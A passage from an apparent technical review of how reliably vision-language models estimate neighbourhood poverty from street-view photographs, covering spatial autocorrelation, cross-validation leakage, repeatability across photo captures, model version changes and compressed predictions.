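Part of the argument is about housing costs, which nearly double London's poverty rate. The index gives more weight to health and education, on which the city does relatively well, than to the domain that includes housing. Within that domain, distance to a post office counts as much as homelessness.

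The other part is scale. Rich and poor Londoners often live on neighbouring streets, as they did on Charles Booth's Victorian poverty maps, and an average over both can look unremarkable. If 300 people live on an estate where half are poor, and 1,200 people live around it in streets where 10% are poor, the area's overall poverty rate is 18%.

A VLM that matched the index perfectly would have the same gaps. Photographs might help with the second problem, because researchers can keep the estimates for each street instead of averaging them, and a run-down estate may look different from the terraces around it. They are unlikely to help with the first, because a well-kept house looks the same whether its tenants spend a fifth of their income on rent or half of it, so the city would have to ask the tenants.

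## How spatial dependence changes the evidence

Poor block groups in Phoenix tend to border other poor block groups, and a VLM that misjudges one street will probably misjudge the next one in the same direction. The usual formulas for standard errors treat every area as a separate piece of evidence, so they can make a study look more precise than it is when neighbouring areas resemble each other.

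### Moran's I

The standard measure of spatial dependence is Moran's I:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of areas, x̄ is the mean of their values, wᵢⱼ is 1 if areas i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. With these weights, the formula divides the average product of deviations from the mean over neighbouring pairs by the average squared deviation. Two neighbours on the same side of the mean give a positive product.

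Take nine invented areas in a three-by-three grid, with the same poverty rates arranged in two ways:

| Arrangement | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10, 10, 20 | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 30 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 10, 30, 20 | 30, 10, 20 | 10, 30, 20 | −0.88 |

Both grids have a mean of 20 and 12 pairs of areas that share an edge. In the smooth grid, multiplying the two deviations from the mean in each pair and adding the products gives 400, or 33.3 per pair. The squared deviations average 66.7, so I is 33.3/66.7, or 0.50. In the mixed grid, the products add up to −700. If values were scattered at random, I would average −1/(n − 1), which is −0.125 here and practically zero for 1,145 areas.

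The result also depends on which areas count as neighbours. Howell and colleagues included areas that touch only at a corner, and under that rule the smooth grid's value falls to 0.30. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted all places within 1,000 metres as neighbours in *City landscape in sight*, a study of views from apartment windows in Wuhan.

### How many independent areas 1,145 neighbours are worth

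Two smooth maps can correlate by chance. If each has a few broad patches of high and low values, and a patch on one happens to overlap a similar patch on the other, hundreds of areas agree at once. An ordinary significance test counts these as hundreds of separate agreements.

The effective sample size is the number of independent areas that would give equally precise results. Suppose the areas lie along a line, and neighbouring values have a correlation of a in one series and b in the other, fading to a² and b² two steps away, and so on. For testing whether the two series are correlated,

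effective n = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

If neighbouring areas correlate at 0.7 in both series, the product ab is 0.49, and the 1,145 areas count as about 390 independent ones. All 1,145 count in full if either series has no spatial dependence, because ab is then zero.

The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, so it rises from 0.030 with 1,145 independent areas to 0.051 with 390. A correlation of 0.08 would be significant with the larger number but not with the smaller. The effective sample size usually shrinks more on a map than on a line, because each area has close neighbours on every side. If the 1,145 areas formed a square grid and both correlations faded with distance at the same rate as before, they would be equivalent to only about 100 independent areas.

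Real maps don't follow such neat rules. Clifford, Richardson and Hémon published a test in 1989 that estimates the effective sample size from the data. It measures how similar each series' values are at each distance, and from this works out how much the correlation r would vary by chance if the two series were unrelated. Then

effective n = 1 + 1 / (variance of r),

and the usual t-test for a correlation uses that number instead of n. Dutilleul modified the test in 1993 so that it works better in small samples.

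GPT-4o's correlation of 0.77 with benchmark poverty would easily pass this test, even with 100 effective areas. But its precision would suffer. If the uncertainty grew by the same factor as in the line example, the interval for R² would widen from 0.54–0.65 to roughly 0.50–0.69. (The formula applies strictly to unrelated series, so this is only a rough guide.)

### Narrow intervals, leakage and clustered errors

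A larger standard error accounts for only one consequence of spatial dependence. It doesn't correct for leakage, which makes the accuracy score itself too high, or for errors that cluster in one part of a city.

Leakage can occur when researchers fit a model on some areas and test it on neighbouring ones. A flexible model can learn to recognise a district, perhaps from its street lamps, and return the district's typical poverty rate. It will then do well on held-out streets in that district but badly in districts outside its training data.

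A VLM used without training avoids this problem because it has not been fitted to the neighbours' benchmark values. Calibrating its answers can bring the problem back. A calibration line like the one for Phoenix has only two coefficients, far too few to memorise districts, but a network fine-tuned on thousands of labelled images could memorise them. Researchers can guard against this leakage with spatial cross-validation, which keeps test areas away from training areas. Only four of the 33 studies of building attributes that Tan reviewed used it.

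Using an untrained VLM doesn't prevent narrow intervals or clustered errors. Errors can cluster because one developer built a whole district in the same materials, or because the photographs come from one capture campaign (a period in which a street-view operator photographs many streets of a city). Clustered errors don't cancel well in an average. For the 27 redlined block groups, each with a typical error of 14 points after rescaling, the typical error of their average is

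14 × √((1 + 26c) / 27),

where c is the average correlation between the errors of two block groups. If c is zero, the result is the 2.7 points calculated earlier for independent errors. It rises to 5.1 points if c is 0.1 and to 8.0 if c is 0.3.

Researchers can check for this by calculating Moran's I for the errors instead of the poverty rates. Controlling for many local characteristics doesn't necessarily remove the clustering. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, Ben-David (2026) used a regression on 25 tract characteristics to model how often households in 71,076 US census tracts failed to mail back their 2010 census forms. Moran's I for the errors was still 0.399.

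### What the spatial-lag model can fix

The spatial-lag version of the Phoenix regression includes a ρ term for the outcome in adjoining block groups, and so assumes that poverty in one block group raises poverty next door.

A spatial-error model instead assumes that neighbours are alike because they share conditions missing from the data, such as a school district or a local housing market. Ben-David compared it with the lag model on the census data. The lag model reduced Moran's I for the errors from 0.399 to 0.054, and the error model reduced it to −0.045. But a formal test for the type of dependence gave much stronger support to the error model (a statistic of 9,319) than to the lag model (357). A lag model can therefore remove most of the clustering from the errors and still be wrong about why neighbours are alike.

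A version of the lag model that also used the neighbours' characteristics fit the full data best, but it was the least accurate of the leading models at predicting regions left out of the fitting.

If the lag model accounts for the spatial dependence in Phoenix, its standard errors become more reliable, but the model can't correct a VLM that overrates poverty wherever buildings are old. The lag model also makes the sources harder to compare, because each has its own ρ, and the neighbours' average in GPT-4o's version includes GPT-4o's errors. Howell and colleagues report neither ρ nor Moran's I for the residuals, so readers can't tell how much dependence the model removed.

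### Resampling block groups or whole blocks

The separate Phoenix regressions do allow for some dependence. In the version with ZIP-code baselines, Howell and colleagues used clustered standard errors, which allow errors within a ZIP code to be correlated:

| Compared with | ACS effect (standard error) | GPT-4o effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.89 (0.31) | 0.96 (0.29) |
| Stable/declining | 0.41 (0.31) | 0.40 (0.28) |

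The effects in the bottom row look almost identical, but neither differs significantly from zero. The much narrower interval quoted for the average ACS effect, 0.56 to 0.72, comes from the bootstrap that drew block groups one at a time.

Each draw of that bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the block groups and includes many others more than once. Any pair of neighbours appears together in only about 40% of draws. This complicates the spatial-lag version, which uses the average of each block group's neighbours. The preprint doesn't explain how the team handled missing or repeated neighbours.

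A bootstrap that draws areas one at a time also understates the uncertainty when errors cluster. It is meant to imitate the other samples that chance could have produced, and in those samples the errors across a district would rise or fall together. Independent draws mix areas from all over the city, so these shared movements mostly cancel out.

A block bootstrap resamples neighbouring block groups together. The researchers would divide the map into blocks wider than the distance over which errors are correlated, then draw whole blocks with replacement. They would keep all three rows of data for every block group in the drawn blocks, then refit the regression as before.

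Suppose the 27 redlined areas form nine clusters of three, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the areas' average is then 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be with independent errors. If the standard error of the difference between the GPT-4o and ACS effects grew by the corresponding factor of √2, it would rise from 0.13 to 0.18 SD. The smallest equivalence margin that the Phoenix poverty result could pass would rise from about 0.32 to 0.41 SD.

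The method may not work well in Phoenix because the redlined areas there probably lie close together. If they all fell into three of 50 blocks, about 5% of draws would contain no redlined area, and three blocks would be too few to show much about how redlined districts vary. Smaller blocks would put neighbouring areas in separate blocks again, which is another reason to pool several cities.

### Random and blocked scores for the same model

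Spatial cross-validation usually divides the map into blocks and holds out whole blocks for testing. Some researchers also leave a gap between the training and test areas. *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* (2026), which estimates incomes in São Paulo from places listed on Google Maps, held out two stripes of the city and discarded all areas within 3 kilometres of them.

Peng and colleagues published both kinds of score for the window views in Wuhan. They had 304 people compare 499 views in pairs, turned the choices into scores, and trained a neural network to predict these from the images. In the random version, the training and test images had an average of 46.5 map hexagons in common. In the blocked version they had none. These are the average R² values:

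| Rating | Random | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.758 | 0.748 |
| Oppressiveness | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Vividness | 0.628 | 0.562 |

Leakage made little difference here. Even the drop for vividness, 0.066, is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.081 across the five blocked test rounds. But the raters were judging the view itself, so the picture contained nearly everything the network needed. Poverty is much less visible, so a model trained to estimate it is more likely to learn to recognise the district instead. The blocks also had no gap between them, so some test views may still have been close to training views.

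Leakage seems to matter more for official statistics. *CITYREP* (2026) compared 11 models on eight tasks in eight cities, though only two used street-view images. Random splits raised scores on most tasks and changed the ranking of the models, so a city relying on random splits could choose the wrong model. Scores rose most for finely mapped quantities such as population, where a random test area nearly always has a training area close by. They rose less for economic output, which was mapped in much coarser units.

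*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested a model that uses mobile-phone and satellite data to map poverty in Sri Lanka. It measured recall, the share of the poorest areas that the model finds when it selects a quarter of all areas. Recall was 0.870 with random splits and 0.829 when the researchers held out whole administrative divisions. They caution that leakage may not explain the entire gap, because predicting a whole missing division is also harder.

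### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have long argued about whether the harder task is the right test, as Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) describe in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020) favour spatial separation, because testing a model next to its training points shows only that it can predict nearby places. In Ploton and colleagues' study, R² for forest biomass in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method.

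Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy" that holding out large blocks overstates a map's errors when the sampled places cover the region well. Every point on such a map is close to a sampled place, but holding out blocks forces the model to predict from much further away. They recommend checking the map against a random sample of its locations, or using random cross-validation if no such sample exists. But in their simulations, random cross-validation greatly overstated accuracy when the sampled places were clustered.

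Linnenbrink and colleagues propose matching the test to the places the model has to predict. They measure how far each of those places is from the nearest training point, then choose test groups so that the distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. The result resembles random cross-validation if the training points are spread evenly, and blocking if the model has to predict a distant region.

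They tested this on simulated forest maps with four sampling patterns. The matched method estimated the true error reliably in three of them. In the fourth, where the model had to predict an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation overstated the map's accuracy. In that case they advise using predictions only for places that resemble the training data.

I think this largely settles the matter for image estimates, since the right test depends on what a city plans to do. A city that surveys a random 100 of its 1,145 areas and calibrates a VLM to fill in the rest should use random cross-validation, because blocking would make the estimates look worse than they are. A city that uses a calibration from elsewhere needs a test that holds out whole cities. Accuracy can vary a lot between held-out places. The Sri Lankan study held out one province at a time, and recall was 0.944 in Western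 Province but 0.461 in Northern Province.

Researchers who don't know how others will use their model can publish both scores. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, did this for land-use maps made from overhead images and treated the two scores as bounds on the true performance. Blocking lowered the score for overlap with the correct map by up to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the difference between the five models they compared.

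### Changing the size or boundaries of areas

Agreement between image estimates and a benchmark also depends on the areas used for the comparison. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In 1979, Openshaw and Taylor showed that regrouping Iowa's 99 counties into larger zones could make the correlation between age and voting strongly positive or strongly negative.

Larger areas often give a higher R² without any improvement in the estimates. Suppose calibrated image estimates account for 60% of the variance in benchmark poverty, as in Phoenix, and a city merges its block groups in fours. Suppose also that the estimates for any two block groups in a merged area have a correlation of 0.7. The new R² then depends on how strongly the errors within a merged area are correlated:

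| Correlation between errors | R² for merged areas |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 |

If the errors are independent, averaging over merged areas removes most of them but keeps most of the real differences between areas. If the errors cluster as strongly as the estimates do, merging doesn't improve the fit. Studies that use different geographic units are therefore hard to compare. Gebru and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 for income was across whole cities, while GPT-4o's 0.77 for poverty was across block groups, so the higher figure doesn't show that counting cars works better than GPT-4o.

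Boundaries matter even when the size of the areas stays the same. Take the four invented areas again, with benchmark rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and the set of image estimates that reverses the order within each pair: 20%, 10%, 40% and 30%. Place A and B in the top row of a square and C and D in the bottom row, then merge them in two ways:

| Merged areas | Benchmark | Image estimates |
|---|---|---|
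| A with B, C with D | 15%, 35% | 15%, 35% |
| A with C, B with D | 20%, 30% | 30%, 20% |

Merging by rows gives perfect agreement, but merging by columns puts the two new areas in the wrong order, even though the original estimates are the same.

Census boundaries often run down the middle of a street. A camera on such a street that faces north, east, south and west, as in Phoenix, also photographs houses in the neighbouring block group. The estimates for the two areas are therefore based partly on the same houses, and are more alike than the areas themselves. The effect is strongest in small block groups, where a larger share of the streets lie on a boundary.

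A city should therefore measure agreement for the areas it will use in its decisions. If it awards grants by block group, estimates with a high R² for tracts or districts could still have block-group errors that lead it to fund the wrong places.

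## Whether estimates repeat and can track change over time

People use official data largely to compare one year with another. If a neighbourhood's reported poverty rate rises from 20% to 25%, they need to know that the method would have given 20% both times if nothing had changed. Close agreement with a benchmark at one date doesn't show this, because errors that are small compared with the differences between neighbourhoods can be large compared with the changes within a single neighbourhood.

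Suppose true poverty rates in a city have an SD of 10 percentage points across areas, and the estimates have random errors with an SD of 5 points. Real differences then make up 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in the estimates. Suppose also that changes in the true rates over five years have an SD of 4 points. Subtracting the earlier estimate from the later one adds their error variances, so real change makes up only 16/(16 + 25 + 25), or 24%, of the variance in estimated change.

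Errors that are the same at both dates cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If a VLM overestimates poverty by 10 points wherever buildings are old, and the buildings stay, that error doesn't affect the estimated change. The accuracy of the estimated change depends on how much the error differs from one round of photographs to the next.

### Photographing an unchanged street again

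Tan tested whether estimates repeat in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, using CityPulse, a dataset of Street View captures from Boston, Seattle, San Francisco, Oakland and Los Angeles between 2007 and 2023. Annotators had inspected every image and marked where substantial redevelopment occurred. Tan took the 435 viewpoints where they had marked none and paired each image with the one from the next visit at the same compass heading, which gave 4,648 pairs. The camera positions at consecutive visits were typically 1.4 metres apart.

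Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every image from 0 to 10 on twelve items. Six were impressions (safe, lively, beautiful, wealthy, boring, depressing), and six were closer to a street audit (greenery, pavement condition, building condition, street furniture, enclosure, visual order). These are the average differences between two scores:

| What differed | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same request again | 0.01 |
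| JPEG quality of 88 instead of 92 | 0.52 |
| Order of the twelve questions | 0.53 |
| A new photograph of an unchanged street | 0.80 |
| A different street in the same city | 1.19 |

A new photograph of the same street therefore shifts its score by two-thirds of the gap between two streets. For "lively" the ratio is 111%, so scores from two visits to the same street differ more than scores from two different streets. The change in JPEG quality is invisible but shifts the scores about as much as reordering the questions. Tan measured the first three rows on 40 images from another dataset, but a later test on 400 of the study's own images gave similar results for re-encoding (0.54) and reordering (0.59).

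The two-thirds figure compares the shift between single photographs of one street with the difference between two streets' averages over all their photographs. Single photographs of different streets differ by 1.57 points, and the shift is about half of that. Tan's choice suits a map meant to show lasting differences between places, but comparing single photographs in both cases is somewhat more favourable to the model.

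Some of the 0.80-point average difference may reflect real changes, such as new signs or fresh paint, because the annotators marked only substantial redevelopment. Such changes can't be the main cause, because the average difference is 0.75 points even for visits less than a year apart. At one Oakland viewpoint, the scores moved by 1.08 points between June 2021 and January 2023. Nothing had been built or removed, but the trees had lost their leaves and the second day was overcast. When Tan asked the same model directly whether the street had physically changed, the answer was no.

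### What averaging removes

To separate the model's contribution from the photograph's, Tan scored pairs of images from 200 of the unchanged viewpoints with the questions in several orders. With one order, the variance of the difference between visits was 1.46. Averaging over four orders reduced it to 0.90, which fits

variance = 0.71 + 0.75/k,

where k is the number of orders. The 0.75 arises in the scoring and shrinks as k grows. The 0.71 comes from what the two photographs show, and no amount of rescoring removes it. Since the typical difference depends on the square root of the variance, removing half the variance lowers it only from 0.84 to about 0.6 points.

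Asking the questions in one fixed order doesn't remove the noise from question order, because the effect of an order varies from photograph to photograph. Repeating an identical request doesn't help much either, since the answers are similar and the effect of the order remains. In Phoenix, GPT-4o answered five times per image. If it behaves like Gemini, those repeats removed less noise than five different question orders would have.

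Averaging over two camera directions costs one extra request per visit and reduces the difference from 0.80 to 0.64 points.

Tan also tried to predict the remaining shifts from six image statistics, including brightness, contrast and sharpness, along with the season and the time between visits. The image statistics can reveal bad weather, especially fog, which has a distinct profile. But the best model did worse than a constant guess on ten of the twelve items, and its highest result was 7.5% of the variance in the shifts, for greenery. A city therefore can't remove the effect of a dull day with a simple correction.

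Season mainly affects estimates of vegetation. In Boston and Seattle, greenery scores differed by 1.51 points between a visit with leaves on the trees and one without, compared with 0.87 when the trees were in leaf on both visits or bare on both. Older methods have the same problem. *Quantifying seasonal bias in street view imagery for urban form assessment* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found an average seasonal error of 54% in the Green View Index across 40 cities.

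### The reliability of one photograph

Here the intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in single-image scores comes from lasting differences between viewpoints, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. The average over the twelve items was 0.58. Among the items that Tan reports separately, it was:

| Item | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Greenery | 0.80 |
| Beautiful | 0.68 |
| Wealthy | 0.67 |
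| Safe | 0.57 |
| Lively | 0.47 |
| Pavement condition | 0.40 |

Trees and buildings usually remain between visits, while the pedestrians change and a road can look very different when wet. Visits to a viewpoint typically span 11 years, so these values probably understate reliability over shorter periods.

Low reliability for pavement fits poorly with the view that VLMs are best at visible conditions. Cracks are visible, and a city could check them, but a single photograph scored by this model records them poorly. The city can take more photographs to estimate pavement condition at one date, but to measure change it needs more from both dates, and it can't go back and take extra ones for the first.

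### Scores that rise on unchanged streets

Averaging cancels out the shifts only if they go up as often as down. On eleven of the twelve items, Gemini scored the later photograph of an unchanged street as slightly better on average. The largest shifts were for wealth (0.118 points) and building condition (0.110), while greenery scores barely shifted.

Across all items, scores drifted by 0.028 points per year between captures. If that continued for ten years, the drift would reach 0.28 points, about as much as redevelopment changes a score. The estimates would then show a city slowly getting richer and tidier even if the city hadn't changed.

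Part of the drift probably comes from better cameras, since the later images were sharper, brighter and higher in contrast. Adjusting for the image statistics reduces the drift to 0.018 points per year. The rest may come from small repairs that the annotators didn't record, which would be real improvement, or from some aspect of image quality that the statistics miss. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

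### Finding the streets that changed

The scores respond to redevelopment. The annotators had marked redevelopment in 224 intervals between visits, and Tan compared these with 2,367 intervals at unchanged viewpoints. After Tan balanced the cities, scores on redeveloped streets fell by 0.35 points for greenery and rose by 0.24 for building condition, 0.20 for wealth and 0.19 for enclosure.

These averages are small compared with the noise at any one viewpoint. Tan used the area under the curve to measure how well the scores identify individual redeveloped streets. This is the chance that a randomly chosen redeveloped step has a larger change in score than a randomly chosen unchanged step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average change over all twelve items gave 0.60, and using only the four items that respond to redevelopment raised this to 0.65.

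A planner who inspected the 10% of steps with the largest change on those four items would find redevelopment in one in five of them and miss three-quarters of all redevelopment. In a real city, fewer of the inspected steps would show redevelopment, because the dataset has an unusually large share of redeveloped streets. If redevelopment affected 1% of steps and the detection rates stayed the same, about 3% of the inspected steps would show it.

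A model shown both photographs and asked what changed may report change far more often than annotators do. In a small test with 172 image pairs from four viewpoints, Gemini reported a change in 98% of pairs, while the annotators had marked 14%. Telling it to ignore details such as weather and parked cars, and to report only substantial change, reduced its figure to 77%. Some of the reported changes were real but minor, such as a new stop sign or a repainted kerb, so the result depends heavily on how the prompt defines change.

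### How many locations a district needs

Averaging over a district reduces the noise. At unchanged viewpoints, the change between visits has an SD of about 0.83 points once the two camera directions are averaged. By the earlier rule of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest detectable change with n independent locations is

2.8 × 0.83 / √n.

This is 0.3 points with 60 locations and 0.2 points with 140. At one location every 50 metres, 60 locations cover about 3 kilometres of street and 140 cover about 7 kilometres.

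But neighbouring streets often share a capture campaign, and so also a season and possibly a day's weather. Tan treated all captures of one city in one month as a campaign. Changes at two viewpoints correlated at 0.06 if both of their visits fell in the same two campaigns, and at 0.00 if they came from different ones. A correlation of 0.06 looks negligible, but averaging never removes it. The standard error becomes

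0.83 × √((1 + 0.06 × (n − 1)) / n),

which gives these smallest detectable changes:

| Locations | Independent errors | Same two campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 140 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.57 |

Increasing the number of locations from 60 to 1,000 barely reduces the standard error. For greenery, errors at different locations have a correlation of 0.26 because each campaign's photographs show trees in the same season. The standard error for greenery therefore can't fall below 0.47 points, however many locations are added, and that alone is more than the effect of redevelopment.

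A city can detect changes below the floor by comparing the district with unchanged streets from the same two campaigns. If an overcast month lowers every score by 0.2 points, the drop appears in both groups and cancels. The steady drift also cancels if the intervals between visits are similar. The unchanged streets add their own noise, so detecting a change of 0.3 points takes about 113 locations in each of two equal groups instead of 60. Tan calculates that without such controls, the district would need locations from at least four pairs of campaigns.

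Tan made the controlled comparison for the 92 redeveloped steps that had unchanged counterparts in the same campaigns. The effects on greenery (−0.31 points) and building condition (0.29) stayed about the same size, though the effect on building condition was no longer quite statistically significant. The effects on wealth (0.16) and enclosure (0.07) shrank and could have been due to chance.

Controls are harder to find for poverty. Building permits can show which streets had no construction, but not whether residents lost their jobs. The city would need to survey some areas at both dates to learn how poverty changed there. A survey sample renewed every round could also correct the error shared by all estimates from the same photo campaign, as long as the surveyed areas were photographed in the same campaigns as the rest.

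The Phoenix study used photographs from about four locations per block group. Based on Tan's figures, the smallest change that four locations could reveal is about 1.2 points, as large as the average gap between two streets. This comparison is rough because the Phoenix study used four camera directions, a different model and a different question. Still, 17 images can be far too few to tell whether a block group has changed, even if they are enough to compare it with 1,145 others.

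### When the model or the archive changes

Tan sent the same 400 images twice, two months apart, with the same request and naming the same model. The scores differed by 0.58 points on average. On six items, the second set of scores was shifted in one direction, by up to 0.32 points. The cause is unknown because the service returned no version number and Tan had no record of which of Google's servers had handled the first batch.

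This would be a serious problem for an official series, because a city that compared this year's scores with last year's stored scores could report a citywide improvement that came from an unannounced change to the provider's model. Tan advises scoring all visits in one batch with one version, which means rescoring the old photographs every time.

However, the old photographs may no longer exist. CityPulse published 8,846 image identifiers in January 2024, and by August 2026 only 51% still returned an image. Google's terms also forbid redistributing the images, so Tan's data release contains identifiers and scores but no pictures. A city could keep photographs it commissioned itself.

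Crowdsourced images are easier to keep but come from many cameras. Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas through a narrow and a wide virtual camera, so both pictures showed the same scene at the same moment. Gemini classified the scene as physically changed in 57.5% of cases. Converting both pictures to a common field of view reduced this to 5%.

Models become unavailable even faster than photographs. Google's Gemini API release notes (2026) list 13 August 2026 as the release date of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Tan used in a separate test. By 8 October, Google was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's main model, to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Google had announced this change a month earlier.

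Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that such rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because software keeps receiving answers, but from a different model and with no error message. The replacement also drops the temperature setting, which Tan had set to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Tan accessed Gemini through an intermediary, so other access routes may behave differently.

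When a statistical office changes its method, it can run the old and new methods side by side and measure the break in the series. A city using a commercial VLM would have to do this every time the provider replaced the model, possibly within a few weeks. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the city can store the file and run it on its own computers. Yao and colleagues ran Gemma 3 27B on a single graphics card, using 18 GB of memory. Differences in weather between photographs could still affect the estimates, even if the model stayed the same.

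### Other models and other outcomes

Tan's main results come from one model's scores for how streets look in five American cities. "Wealthy" is the closest of the twelve items to poverty, but a score of 6 for apparent wealth is not an income estimate, and nobody knows what change in the poverty rate a shift of 0.8 points would correspond to.

A few tests cover other models, but the full re-photography test does not. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 150 images with a shorter prompt, its scores shifted by 0.49 points after Tan reordered the questions and by 0.24 after re-encoding, so Gemini isn't the only model sensitive to question order. Tan also degraded the same images with simulated fog, rain, blur and other faults, and gave them to Qwen, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Wherever the faults clearly shifted a model's scores on average, the shift was towards a worse-looking street. The size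 of the shift varied between models, so a correction measured on one wouldn't fit another.

The newer models that Yao and colleagues tested look steadier. Any two of the five shuffled runs gave the same label 86% of the time for GPT-5.4, 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this agreement may come from the answer format, because a few broad labels hide small shifts that a ten-point scale would show. Every run also used the same photograph, so the test leaves out the variation that comes from taking a new one, which accounted for half the variance Tan found.

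The best evidence on changes in wealth itself comes from satellites. *Deep Learning for Satellite Image Time Series Analysis* (2024), a review, reports that subtracting two separate estimates is a poor way to measure changes in poverty. *KidSat* (2024), a benchmark for mapping child poverty, found that satellite images show differences between places better than changes over time.

Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, tried to close this gap. They trained a model called Tempov on three million pairs of satellite images of the same places at different dates, chosen to vary in season, so that it would learn to ignore seasonal differences. They then fitted it to household wealth from two censuses about ten years apart. These are its R² values on places left out of the fitting:

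| Country | Wealth, earlier census | Wealth, later census | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Mozambique | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Tempov shows that a model trained for the purpose can track change in wealth from images, at least over a decade. Several competing models that estimated levels of wealth reasonably well did little better than chance at estimating change. Tempov's result may not extend to a VLM that scores each photograph separately and has not been trained to measure change.

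The satellite study also tests the cheap alternative of reusing an old census. Wealth in the earlier census predicted wealth in the later one with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where predicting the later average for every place would have been more accurate. Old figures can go badly out of date in ten years. But Tempov's results on change depended on full census data at both dates. When Zheng and colleagues gave it the whole later census and only 5% of the earlier one, R² for change fell to 0.31 in Malawi and 0.29 in Mozambique.

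## Unequal errors between neighbourhoods and their effect on later analysis

A model's errors can average out to zero across a city even when it underestimates poverty in poor areas and overestimates it in rich ones. Using those estimates to evaluate a policy or divide a budget carries the errors into the result. Researchers who map wealth from satellite images found this problem before VLMs were in use, and most of the evidence comes from their work.

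### Why predictions vary less than the truth

Suppose two streets look identical in photographs, but 10% of households are poor on one and 30% on the other. A model trained to minimise its squared error will estimate 20% for both, because that single guess has the smallest average squared error. Its estimates will therefore miss the 20-point difference between the streets.

The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever the images explain only part of the variation. For the best possible predictions,

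variance of predictions = R² × variance of true values.

If R² is 0.6 and true poverty rates have an SD of 10 points, the predictions have an SD of 7.7 points. Predicted poverty rates are therefore too low in poor areas and too high in rich ones.

Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, worked out what this does to a policy evaluation. They wanted to know whether extending the electricity grid had made Ugandan villages wealthier. Household surveys didn't return to the same villages, so the researchers trained a neural network on satellite images and survey data from 25 African countries, then used it to estimate village wealth for every year from 2006 to 2016. If

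predicted wealth = α + φ × true wealth,

then comparing the growth of connected and unconnected villages cancels α but leaves φ, and the measured effect is φ times the true one.

To bring φ closer to 1, they divided villages into fifths by wealth and penalised the network for the largest average error in any fifth. The estimated effect of electricity was then 0.22 points on their wealth index (95% interval 0.08 to 0.37). The ordinary training method gave a higher R² but an estimated effect of 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.24), which is not statistically significant. Picking the model with the best R² can therefore change a study's conclusion, although the true effect is unknown and 0.22 may not be right.

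### A policy effect of 5 points measured as 3

Suppose a policy lowers poverty by 5 points, and a model's predictions move 0.6 points for every true point. The measured effect is 3 points. Random errors in a survey would only widen the interval. These are the average results and typical 95% intervals if true rates have an SD of 10 points, the survey error is 6 points and the predictions have an R² of 0.6:

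| Areas in each group | Survey with random error | Compressed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 (1.8 to 8.2) | 3 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| 10,000 | 5 (4.7 to 5.3) | 3 (2.8 to 3.2) |

With 100 areas, the interval from the predictions just about includes the right answer. With 10,000 it confidently excludes it.

This mistake is common. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed papers in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that measured outcomes with satellites, mobile phones or similar sources. Half of them predicted the outcome first and then compared average predictions between groups. The paper's re-analysis of a programme to reduce crop burning in India suggested that this method understated the programme's effect by 47%.

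### Compression in VLM estimates

A prompted VLM's answers seem to vary too little, as *CityLens* reports for many direct answers. They could in principle vary too much instead, because the model is not trained to minimise its squared error on poverty rates.

Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, measured the compression. They asked four VLMs whether street scenes in 56 cities looked safe or unsafe, and compared the answers with labels based on people's judgements. When the share of scenes labelled unsafe rose by 10 points from one city to another, the share that the VLM called unsafe rose by:

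- 2.3 points for LLaVA 1.6 7B
- 5.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite
- 5.3 points for GPT-5.1
- 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B

The benchmark here is an impression of safety rather than an official figure. However, GPT-5.1 is much newer than the models in most tests, and its answers were still compressed by almost half.

For poverty in Phoenix, GPT-4o's estimates had an R² of 0.60 and a calibration slope of 2.2. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the estimates on the benchmark, 0.27. So a 5-point difference in benchmark poverty goes with a difference of only about 1.4 points in GPT-4o's raw estimates.

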